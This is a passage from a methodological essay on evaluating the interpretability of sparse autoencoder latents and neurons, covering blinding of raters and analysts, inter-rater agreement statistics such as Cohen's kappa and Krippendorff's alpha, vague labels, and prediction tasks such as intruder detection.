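Comparisons between layers are even less reliable. Another layer in the study scored 60 percent, but the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points, so chance could well explain it. The estimate for the whole model is more precise. Across all 12 layers, the raters approved about 288 of 360 latents, which is again 80 percent but with an interval of roughly 76 to 84. To estimate a single layer's rate to within five points either way, the team would have needed to rate about 250 of its latents. Bricken and colleagues say the labour involved kept their own sample small.

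These intervals account only for sampling error. A stricter pair of raters might have approved 18 of the same 30 latents, and we couldn't calculate that from the first pair's answers. Kissane and colleagues similarly warn that raters can be overconfident about a latent with several meanings, or can miss an abstract pattern that the display doesn't make clear.

### What to hide from a rater

Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, define working blind as not knowing which treatment each subject received and, ideally, not knowing the study's purpose or expected outcome either. In a rating study these are separate things to hide:

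- **The condition** is where an item came from, for example a latent or a neuron, or one SAE design or another.
- **The hypothesis** is what the study is testing. If the study is checking a particular label, the rater should not see the label before describing the unit.
- **The hoped-for result** is the answer the team wants. A rater might know that a study compares two SAE designs without knowing which one the team invented.

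Jermyn was blind only to the condition. As an author, he knew the paper argued that latents are easier to interpret than neurons. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call their study "double-blind", but that term usually means hiding the treatment from both the subjects and the experimenters, and latents have no expectations that could bias the results.

Blinding raters to condition protects the difference between two conditions much better than it protects the score for either one. Suppose a hopeful rater counts doubtful items as interpretable, which raises the share of interpretable latents from 50 to 60 percent and the share of interpretable neurons from 30 to 40. If the rater can't tell latents from neurons, the difference is still 20 points, but both shares are too high. The difference between latents and neurons in Bricken and colleagues' study is therefore better protected than the median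 score of 12. Kissane and colleagues had no comparison set, so nothing offsets the effect of generous or strict raters on their percentages. They could have mixed in random directions, as the BERT study did, and hidden from raters which items were random.

Bricken and colleagues also made a comparison for which they describe no blinding. They trained an SAE on a network whose weights they had shuffled, and reported that they could make little sense of the SAE's latents, apart from those that responded to single tokens. A rater who knows that the weights were shuffled may give up on a puzzling latent sooner, so blind rating would have made the contrast with the original network more convincing.

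Even when nobody tells a rater the condition, the look of the data can reveal it. *Rigor Me This*, a guide to rigorous laboratory research, gives the example of a test solution with a telltale colour, smell or cloudiness. In interpretability, the sign of an activation can be a similar clue. Marks and colleagues show a neuron that is positive on tokens that start with a capital letter and negative on many others. Their SAE latents can't go below zero, so a rater who sees negative values can tell that they come from a neuron. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents and to underestimate how active latents are. A rater who knew this might recognise a standard SAE from a chart of activations.

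Better formatting can remove some of these clues. A program can rescale the activations, hide negative values and show the same number of examples for each unit, though each change removes information that a rater might need. Formatting can't remove a clue that comes from the outcome itself. If neurons respond to jumbles of unrelated text, a rater who sees a jumble will guess "neuron" and may then stop looking for a pattern.

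To check whether blinding worked, researchers can ask raters to guess which condition each item came from and explain why. Guesses no better than chance suggest that it did. Better guesses are harder to interpret, because they could come from a flaw in the display or from a real difference between the methods. The raters' reasons can help distinguish the two: "The numbers were negative" points to a flaw in the display, while "I couldn't find a pattern" may just restate the rating.

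### How much blinding changes results

*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour, lists conditions that make observations prone to bias: an unclear definition of what to record, a subject that is hard to perceive, a subjective assessment, and an observer with a stake in the result. Ratings of latents by the people who trained the SAE meet all of these conditions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues themselves note that there is no consensus on how to measure whether a latent is interpretable.

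Some of the best measurements of the resulting bias come from medicine, where some trials have used both blinded and unblinded assessors to judge the same outcome. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of 21 such trials, which included 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36 percent.

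An invented trial shows what that means. Suppose that blinded assessors find that treatment failed in 40 of 100 treated patients, and that 50 of 100 untreated patients did badly. The odds of failure are 40/60 in one group and 50/50 in the other, so the odds ratio is 0.67. If unblinded assessors move ten of the treated patients from failure to success, the ratio becomes

(30/70) / (50/50) = 0.43

which is 36 percent lower. The assessors still agree on 190 of the 200 patients.

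The real trials were similar in this respect. Blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78 percent of patients, and in the median trial, reclassifying 3 percent of patients would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors recorded 35 percent fewer failures than blinded ones in the treated groups and 18 percent fewer in the control groups. Hiding which treatment each patient received should prevent this extra leniency toward the new treatment.

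The exaggeration varied widely between trials, and in some the unblinded assessors were less optimistic than the blinded ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from 4 to 57 percent. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials*, a companion review of outcomes measured on scales, found an average exaggeration of 68 percent, with an interval from 14 to 230 percent.

The effect of blinding also seems to depend on the kind of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that blinding assessors makes almost no difference on average when objective and subjective outcomes are pooled, but that treatment effects on subjective outcomes are clearly exaggerated when assessors are not blinded. *The impact of blinding on trial results* treats comparisons within the same trial as more reliable than comparisons between trials, which may differ in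 other ways.

Holman and colleagues compared separate studies in evolutionary biology, matching 83 blind experiments with similar unblinded ones. The unblinded study reported the larger effect in 53 of the pairs, and unblinded effects were about 27 percent larger on average. This is a correlation, and researchers who use blinding may also be more careful in other ways. The team also extracted statistical results from thousands of papers across the life sciences. Unblinded papers had a higher share of significant results, but their exact p-values showed no clear difference from those in blind papers.

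Holman and colleagues describe an experiment that gives more direct evidence that expectations can cause bias. The rats were ordinary animals assigned to students at random. Students who believed that their rats were bred to solve mazes recorded better performances than those who believed that theirs were bred to be bad at it.

The 27 and 36 percent figures come from studies of patients, and the size of the bias probably depends on how ambiguous the examples are, so taking either percentage off every unblinded interpretability score would be a mistake. A research team could measure the bias directly by giving the same latents to two groups of raters and telling only one group which method produced each latent. This would cost little more than an ordinary rating study.

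### Blinding the analysis too

Even when raters don't know the condition, the person who analyses their answers still decides which ratings to exclude, how to count "maybe" and which statistical test to run. The psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter (2015) want more sciences to adopt blind analysis, which extends blinding to this stage. As Stanford News (2015) describes it, a computer alters the data so that scientists don't know their results until they have mostly finished the analysis. Garret Christensen, who wrote about the proposal, notes that particle physicists already had some experience with the method.

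In physics, for example, a program might add a secret number to a measurement of a particle's mass. The team can still look for faults in the detector, correct its software and decide which data to reject. But they can't stop checking for errors as soon as the answer matches the theory, because they don't know the answer. Once the team has made every decision, the program reveals the number and the team subtracts it.

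Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, a blog post about experimental psychology, divides the work between a data manager, who hides the outcome, and an analyst, who designs the analysis. In a comparison of two SAE designs, the data manager could randomly swap the names of the designs within each matched pair of ratings. The analyst would see the real spread of answers, including missing ones and raters who said "yes" to everything, but not which design was rated higher. Once the analyst had chosen the exclusions and the test, the data manager would restore the names.

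Such choices can matter when a result is close to the significance threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a one-sided test of whether Gated SAEs were more interpretable and got a p-value of 0.060. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled it. Their cautious conclusion holds either way, but a team that got 0.04 from a one-sided test might have been tempted to claim that its method was clearly better.

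### A fair answer to the wrong question

Blinding can stop a rater from favouring one method, but it doesn't change what the rating measures. In Bricken and colleagues' rubric, the annotator builds an interpretation from a unit's activations and promoted tokens, then scores how well those same activations and tokens fit it. A high score means that the annotator found a confident, specific and consistent account of what they were shown. That is close to the definition of a plausible explanation, so even a completely unbiased annotator would be measuring plausibility. The promoted tokens give some evidence about how the unit affects the output, but the annotator sees them before settling on an interpretation, so they aren't new evidence that could refute it.

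Even perfectly blinded raters would give good marks to the random directions in BERT, and to the "coff" latent if the display contained only sentences about coffee. They would report honestly and correctly that they saw a pattern. The mistake would be to take that pattern as proof of what the network computes.

Marks and colleagues also used human judgment in a way that could have shown it to be wrong. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. The researchers examined the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including one that responds to words associated with women.

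They removed those 55 latents and tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. Its answers matched the person's gender 54.0 percent of the time, close to chance, down from 87.4 percent. Removing 55 latents chosen with the help of gender labels worked no better.

The researchers describe no blinding for these judgments, but this matters less here because their opinion of the latents did not decide the result. If they had removed the wrong latents, the classifier would probably have stayed biased or become worse at recognising professions. But the test covers all 55 judgments together, so several could be wrong without much effect on the score. It also checks only whether each latent was worth keeping for this task, and a researcher could judge that correctly even if their label for the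 latent was too broad or slightly off.

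## What agreement between raters shows

Even a blinded rater can be unusually strict, careless or tired. The usual check is to have a second person judge the same latents without seeing the first person's answers, then measure how often the two agree. Agreement can't be measured for Bricken and colleagues' interpretability scores, because one annotator produced all of them.

Agreement is evidence of reliability. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) describes reliability as the degree to which a measure gives the same answer, and validity as the degree to which it gives the correct one. A bathroom scale that always adds three kilograms is reliable but not valid. Likewise, if two researchers always give a latent the same wrong label, their labeling is reliable but not valid.

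### Why 90 percent agreement can mean two things

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Some of it would occur even if neither rater looked at the latents. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept their own proportions of "yes" and "no" but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed only as often as random verdicts would.

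Suppose that raters A and B judge whether each of 100 latents is interpretable, first in a lopsided sample and then in a balanced one:

| Sample | Both yes | Both no | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

In the lopsided sample, each rater says yes to 90 latents. Random verdicts would match on "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and on "no" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes 0.82 in all. Kappa is therefore

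(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

In the balanced sample, the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

In the lopsided sample, the raters disagreed on 10 latents, only 8 fewer than the 18 expected from random verdicts at the same rejection rates. In the balanced sample, they also disagreed on 10, which is 40 fewer than the 50 expected. Each rater rejected ten latents in the lopsided sample, but they agreed on only five of them. If someone used rater A's verdicts to decide which latents to throw away, rater B would agree with half of those decisions.

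Interpretability studies can easily end up with lopsided samples, because a successful method produces mostly latents that raters approve. Small samples make the problem worse, because a single borderline latent can change kappa considerably. Kissane and colleagues, for example, judged 30 latents for each SAE. If two raters each rejected 3 of 30 latents, kappa would be 1 if they rejected the same three, 0.63 if they had two rejections in common, and 0.26 if they had one in common.

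In the extreme case, one rater gives every item the same answer and kappa carries no information. If rater A approves everything and rater B approves 95 percent, both the observed and the expected agreement are 95 percent, so kappa is 0. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, kappa was 0.000 for some subsets in which one annotator had chosen the more common answer every time. The study calls kappa "heavily deflated" and relies instead on raw agreement and another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, both of which were high.

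AC1 has the same form as kappa but uses a different baseline. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives this baseline for yes-or-no verdicts as 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "yes" verdicts. In the lopsided sample the baseline is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is 0.88, twice kappa. But two raters who said yes to 90 percent of latents at random would agree 82 percent of the time and have an AC1 of 0.78. Menzner and Leidner conclude that the coefficients measure different things, and that researchers should choose one in advance instead of picking the most favourable result.

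There is also a case for taking a low kappa at face value. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who defend kappa on the grounds that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure in a very homogeneous population. On this view, kappa is low for the lopsided sample because the sample contains so few bad latents that raters have little chance to show they can recognise one. That seems the better reading for interpretability, where researchers want to know whether people can tell a readable latent from an unreadable one. A team could add items that ought to fail, such as the sets of random sentences in the BERT study, but kappa would then partly measure how well raters recognise random sets, which is easier.

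### More raters and ordered answers

Cohen's kappa handles two raters who both judge every item. Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice when there are more raters, when some ratings are missing, or when the answers have an order, as "no", "maybe" and "yes" do. It works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

When answers have an order, a "yes" and a "maybe" count as a smaller disagreement than a "yes" and a "no". Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, give an example in which five people judged 40 newspaper articles about an election. They chose from four answers, ranging from the challenger being a sure loser to being a likely winner, and made 159 of the 200 possible judgments. Most of the disagreements were only one step apart, so alpha was higher when the calculation used the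 order of the answers (0.76) than when it treated them as unrelated categories (0.48).

Hayes and Krippendorff also resampled the ratings 10,000 times to see how much alpha might vary. They got a 95 percent interval from 0.71 to 0.81, and a probability of about 95 percent that the true value was below 0.80, the level researchers customarily require. Krippendorff puts the lowest acceptable value at 0.667, and only for tentative conclusions. On Landis and Koch's popular 1977 scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", but McDonald and colleagues note that Landis and Koch themselves called the scale "clearly arbitrary".

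Alpha also calculates its baseline from all the raters' answers pooled together, whereas kappa uses each rater's answers separately. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa is therefore higher when raters differ systematically. If all ten disagreements in the lopsided sample were latents that A accepted and B rejected, B would be the stricter rater, yet kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.46, while alpha would stay the same.

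### Two annotators and forty features

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports figures for SAE latents from a study of an AI agent that interprets them. For each latent, the agent describes the text that activates it, the output that becomes more likely when researchers amplify it, and how the two are connected. For example, a latent might respond to "cat" and "kitten" and promote "cute" and "lovely".

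Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the plausibility of the proposed connection in 40 of these interpretations from 1 to 5, without seeing the system's scores or each other's. Their weighted kappa was 0.841. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Counting ratings of 4 or 5 as a pass, the researchers agreed on 37 of the 40, which gave an unweighted kappa of 0.826.

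Raw agreement of 92.5 percent is close to the 90 percent in the lopsided sample, but kappa is almost twice as high here. The reported figures imply an expected agreement of only about 57 percent, so the annotators must have marked a good share of the interpretations as failures. This is probably due in part to the sampling, since Liu and colleagues deliberately included latents with low, middle and high scores, whereas 80 percent of the 250 latents in their main experiment passed all of the system's tests.

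The annotators also chose one of three labels for each connection:

- "Equivalent" means that the latent responds to and promotes the same concept.
- "Shift" means that the concepts differ but have a clear link.
- "Break" means that the evidence supports no link.

The two raters agreed on 28 of the 40 items, with a kappa of 0.576. Liu and colleagues call this substantial, but it is moderate on the Landis and Koch scale, and it may still overstate the agreement. A kappa of 0.576 implies that about 29 percent agreement was expected by chance. If two raters use three labels in the same proportions, that figure is at least 33 percent, so these two must have used the labels in different proportions. Hayes and Krippendorff think kappa is too high in such cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which pools the raters' answers to calculate chance agreement, would be at most about 0.56, well below his minimum.

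The weaker result matters more, because one of the paper's main findings depends on the same three labels. Liu and colleagues report that 70.7 percent of 215 latents promote something other than the concept they respond to, a figure that combines Shift and Break. A language model helped assign the labels, and the authors reviewed them. If the annotators mostly confused Shift with Break, the percentage would change little, but if they mostly confused Equivalent with Shift, it could change a great deal. The overall agreement figures don't show which labels they confused.

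The published examples suggest that the line between Equivalent and Shift is hard to draw. One latent responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks", and the paper classifies it as Equivalent. Another responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes", and the paper classifies it as a Shift. A reasonable person could swap those labels. The broader claim, that a description of what activates a latent often misses the latent's effect on the output, seems more reliable than the percentage.

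### When raters are wrong together

Agreement supports correctness only to the extent that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose that two raters each give the right yes-or-no answer for 80 percent of latents. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 68 percent of the time, and when they agree they are right in 94 percent of cases:

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94

Now suppose that the display misleads everyone on 15 percent of latents, and that each rater is right on 94 percent of the rest. Each is still right about 80 percent of the time overall, but they now agree on 90 percent of latents, and when they agree they are right only 83 percent of the time. The second pair would report much better agreement, although their shared verdicts are less reliable. Kappa can't reveal this difference because it is calculated from the raters' answers alone, without reference to the correct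 ones.

Displays do mislead people in this way. In the BERT study, both annotators found patterns in most of the random directions. Raters can also share a habit, such as describing every latent by topic, or be influenced in the same way by whatever the screen shows first.

In November, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) came across a possible case of the last problem in *DECODE*, a visual tool for checking machine-written explanations of SAE latents. Three language models describe each latent, and the tool groups the phrases they agree on. The tool uses this consensus in place of the missing ground truth, following social scientists, who compare how several people classify the same interviews. Kim and colleagues recognise that the three models might share biases, so the tool also displays test scores for each explanation.

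Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers work on 16,384 latents from one layer of an open-weight language model. Two read the activating examples and formed a hypothesis before looking at the consensus. The third read the consensus first, and later reversed three judgments in favour of the machine explanations. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to what one sees first. They recommend an "evidence-first workflow", in which people interpret the examples for themselves and use the consensus only as a check.

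This is weak evidence of anchoring because it comes from one person and three latents. In the case the paper describes most fully, the consensus explanation was "missing". The researcher rejected it after finding few examples that fitted, then changed their mind after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". That could be anchoring, but the researcher may also have been right to reconsider, since an omitted citation is in a sense missing. A proper test would give two groups the same latents, with one group seeing the suggested explanation first and the other seeing the evidence first. Still, showing the evidence first takes almost no extra effort, and it lets raters form a view before they all see the same suggestion.

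Pairwise kappas among the three researchers ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. They differed mainly in how strict they were, with some calling a latent well explained where others saw only noise. Kim and colleagues checked the researchers' verdicts against a reference set of 233 latents. A language model and one of the authors labelled these latents separately, then the author read the model's reasons and settled each case. Combining the three researchers' work gave better results than any one achieved alone, mostly because more latents had human labels in place of a classifier's guesses. Voting added only a little. Kim and colleagues state that the reference set reflects the author's interpretation and isn't independent ground truth, so the improvement shows that the group came closer to one more person's view.

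Another case from the same study shows how raters could agree, be right about what they see, and still miss the problem. One latent responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not to "state". A second responded only to "state". Each looks sensible by itself, and the machine description of the second as references to "state" is accurate. A researcher noticed the arbitrary gap in the first only after reading the two side by side. Ten raters who each looked at the first latent alone would probably all approve the label "words beginning with 'sta'" and miss the exception.

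### One label, 101 features

Raters can also agree easily because the label is vague. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined the labels that Marks and colleagues wrote by hand for their circuit research. There are only 235 different labels for 722 latents in two language models, and 593 of the latents (82.1 percent) share a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applies to 101 latents.

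McCann measures how much a label narrows the search in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking out one latent from 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.50 bits. Someone who knows that the label is "plural nouns" still has 101 candidates and needs another log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. Someone with a label that occurs only once needs no more, because log₂ 1 is 0. The average over the whole collection is

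remaining uncertainty = sum over labels of (n / 722) × log₂ n

where n is the number of latents with a given label. For "plural nouns", the term is (101 / 722) × 6.66 = 0.93. The terms for all 235 labels add up to 2.85 bits. The average label therefore supplies 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70 percent of what it takes to identify a latent. The rest is equivalent to a choice among 2^2.85, or about seven, equally likely candidates.

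Kappa would barely correct for this, because two people who assigned these labels at random in the same proportions would match only about 3 percent of the time. Two raters who both wrote "plural nouns" for all 101 latents would get nearly full credit for agreeing, even though neither had said what distinguishes one of those latents from another. The labeler sometimes knew more than the label conveys. Notes on individual "plural nouns" latents mention algebra, scientific writing and several languages, and 39 of the 70 notes in the collection contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except".

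The figure of 2.85 bits probably overstates the problem for everyday use. It pools two models and many layers, while a researcher normally knows which layer of which model a latent comes from. The labels also lean heavily towards the grammar of nouns and verbs, and latents drawn at random from a whole SAE would probably share labels less often. McCann acknowledges that some repetition may be harmless, because a model could represent the same concept at several stages of its processing. The paper's counts raise a smaller doubt, because it lists 470 latents from one model and 277 from the other, which makes 747, and mentions only one duplicate.

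But latents in the same place can also share a label. The 101 "plural nouns" latents occupy 18 places in the two models, an average of between five and six per place. Nine latents in a single place are all labelled "he". Ronge and colleagues similarly found that machine-written descriptions failed to distinguish five coffee-related latents in one layer. McCann proposes testing whether a label distinguishes a latent from its closest neighbours, using texts that activate either the latent or a neighbour but not both. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5, the same as guessing, even if it described each one accurately.

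### Disagreement worth keeping

Many qualitative researchers would question whether raters should try to agree at all. McDonald and colleagues reviewed papers from two major conferences on how people use computers and found that only about one in nine qualitative studies reported a statistical measure of agreement. They argue that omitting one is often right. For instance, when a team uses its labels to develop an idea, people who attach different meanings to the same label may learn more by discussing the difference than by removing it. Pressure to agree can also exclude a valuable minority perspective.

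In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), two researchers analysed discussions with mental health peer workers and the people they support. They deliberately calculated no agreement score because, in their approach, differences between analysts are "resources for interpretation". *Performing Rigor* (McDonald and Seberger, 2026), a follow-up to the 2019 paper, examines 919 publications that cite that paper and warns against "pseudo-quantitative coding practices". An agreement figure can make a study look rigorous without supporting its conclusions.

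McDonald and colleagues also defend relying on a single expert. An ethnographer who has spent years in a community may notice things that a second rater, working from the notes, could not. Someone who has spent thousands of hours looking at neurons might make the same argument, but it applies less well to interpretability, where researchers usually claim that a network computes something specific rather than interpret what events mean to people. Others can check such a claim without having shared the researcher's experience.

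The same guidelines argue strongly for measuring agreement when a finding depends on counting. "80 percent of latents are interpretable" is such a finding, and so is the 70.7 percent in the study by Liu and colleagues. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and others to studying records of AI behaviour. For subjective judgments, it similarly recommends several raters, ideally blind to the results the researcher expects, along with an agreement statistic and a close look at the cases where raters differ. The statistic should describe the answers people gave before they discussed them, as the figures in *Move Fast and Mend Things* do, because agreement after a discussion may only show who argued best.

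Examining disagreements is especially useful in interpretability because an experiment can settle many of them. If raters had split between "coffee" and "coff" as labels for the latent that also responds to coffins, a majority vote might well have discarded the better label, although a single test sentence could have shown which was better. An experiment can't settle the disagreement among the three DECODE researchers in the same way, because they differed over how many exceptions a good explanation may have. They need a clearer definition, and until they have one, reporting all three verdicts is more informative than reporting only the majority's.

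## Asking people to predict instead of approve

People can approve a label, or agree with each other about it, without having to use it. Researchers can instead ask them to use it in a task with a right answer, such as predicting which of two images activates a unit more strongly. Anyone can check the answer by running both images through the network and comparing the activations. If the label is uninformative or misleading, people who rely on it should do no better than guessing.

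Asking for approval is still common. In perhaps the usual test, described in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), raters look at the inputs that most activate a neuron and report whether a description fits them. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) acknowledges that its user study collected only subjective ratings. Raters can easily approve a bad label. If a neuron responds only to dogs, the label "animal" fits all of its top images, even though the neuron ignores cats and horses.

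In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed a test that the explanation "animal" would fail. Raters marked whether a concept was present in images from across the dataset, without judging any explanation. The researchers then calculated how well those marks correlated with the neuron's activations. Images of cats and horses would lower the correlation, because raters would mark them as animals but the neuron would not respond.

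This is expensive, and raters make mistakes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, were wrong about 13 percent of the time. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, raters with that error rate will wrongly report it in about 130 images for every one that shows it. The team cut the cost of a large comparison from an estimated $108,000 to $720 by showing raters the most informative images and weighting each answer by how likely it was to be right.

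### Finding the intruder

Prediction tasks predate most research on neurons and latents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) studied topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a large document collection into themes. Until then, researchers had mostly shown a few sensible-looking word lists and assumed that the topics meant something.

In the word intrusion task, a person sees six words in random order and tries to pick the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words in one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people quickly pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". Someone guessing at random will be right one time in six.

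Eight Mechanical Turk workers judged each set of words. One topic from *New York Times* articles consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic. If the researchers had asked whether the topic was about politics, most people would probably have said yes.

Chang and colleagues also compared the workers' scores with the standard statistical measure, the probability a model assigns to documents left out of its training. The model that generally did best on this measure scored worst with the workers, and better statistical fit tended to go with less readable topics. The test itself may explain part of this, because the best-fitting model allows topics to be closely related, so an intruder sometimes came from a neighbouring topic and was harder to spot. The result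 is still a reason for caution about SAEs, since their training also rewards statistical fit, which does not directly measure whether people can understand the latents.

### Predicting what a vision unit responds to

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested units in InceptionV1, the classifier in which Olah and colleagues had studied curve neurons. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

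In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92 percent of the time when the reference images were photographs, and 82 percent of the time when they were computer-generated images designed to excite the unit as much as possible. Without any references they were close to chance, so they couldn't work out the answer from the new photographs alone. The generated images clearly helped, but less than the ordinary photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline.

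A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between laypeople and people who knew this kind of network. The sample was small and the task was easy, but the result doesn't support the idea that experience makes people better at reading a unit's examples. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image. People can apparently predict a unit's response even when researchers can't say what the unit responds to.

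In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same task on 767 units from nine vision models. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right around 80 percent of the time. No newer model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters.

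That 80 percent applies only to the most extreme photographs in the dataset. In two of the models, the team also tried photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which still activate the unit more than 99 percent of images do. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with generated references it fell almost to chance. Units that people could interpret well with the most extreme photographs were not reliably interpretable with these. Top-activating examples therefore help people predict a unit's ordinary behaviour much less than its extremes.

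Success at the extremes doesn't show that a unit is special either, because people would probably also do well at an easy prediction task based on random directions in BERT.

### Telling skill from luck

Suppose that someone gets 14 of 20 two-way choices right for one unit. That is 70 percent, which sounds like understanding. But there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely ways for 20 guesses to turn out, and 60,460 of them contain at least 14 correct answers:

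60,460 / 1,048,576 = 0.058

Guessing therefore does at least this well about 6 percent of the time. If a team tested 100 units that nobody could interpret, about six would score 70 percent or more by chance, and showing only those six would look like a success. With 100 predictions per unit, the probability of guessing at least 70 correctly falls to about 4 in 100,000.

The number of options matters as well. Someone who guesses among five options would get 14 or more right out of 20 only about twice in a million attempts. A rough way to compare tasks is

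adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which has the same form as kappa. It treats people as either knowing the answer or guessing, which is too simple, but it puts different designs on one scale. The 92 and 82 percent in the first InceptionV1 experiment become 84 and 64 percent.

### Intruders among language-model latents

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts the intruder task to SAE latents. A rater sees five short passages with some tokens highlighted. Four activate the latent at a similar strength, and the fifth doesn't activate it. Nobody writes a label, so a poor description can't make an interpretable latent score badly.

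People found the intruder 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, which is a score of 56 percent after adjusting for guessing. For the strongest activations, they reached 78 percent. About a third of the 56 latents scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves, but this matters less than in a rating study because wanting a latent to be readable doesn't help anyone find the intruder.

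The average score is more reliable than any single latent's score, because raters typically saw only 10 to 20 sets per latent. With ten sets, someone guessing would get four or more right about 12 percent of the time. There is also much less evidence than for vision models, since all the latents came from one model with 135 million parameters, far smaller than the chatbots people use. The evidence supports the claim that people can recognise what activates many latents in a small model, but less well when the activation is weak.

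### Predicting a model's decisions

Users of an AI system usually care less about single units than about whether to trust a particular decision. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways to explain an image classifier's decisions. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps of the regions that contributed to an answer, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from training photographs. The team recruited 950 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 for each of 19 studies. Most participants could not have named the bird species in many of the photographs, and the team normally hid the class names too, so that people had to use the explanations.

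In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct answer, so random guesses would be correct 25 percent of the time.

| Method and images | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice of four when the model was right | Right choice of four when the model was wrong |
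|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not reported |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not reported |
| GradCAM, objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions, which HIVE attributes to confirmation bias. However, no group judged predictions without explanations, because the class names were hidden and there would have been nothing to judge. The study therefore can't show how much of the belief the explanations caused, and some participants may have tended to answer "correct" anyway. It does show that the explanations did little to help participants tell right predictions from wrong ones.

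GradCAM on birds was close to useless in the agreement task, but in the distinction task, where people could compare four heatmaps, they chose the correct answer 71.2 percent of the time when the model was right. When the model was wrong, they were near chance. They were probably recognising the model's preferred answer, which helps only if that answer is correct. When the team asked directly which answer the model had chosen, participants were right 53.6 percent of the time even on its mistakes. The heatmaps therefore helped people identify the model's answer, but barely helped them judge whether it was correct.

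Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, with the larger margin for high-risk uses. Kim, Meister and colleagues note that their samples were small and that a study with bird experts doing real work would be more informative.

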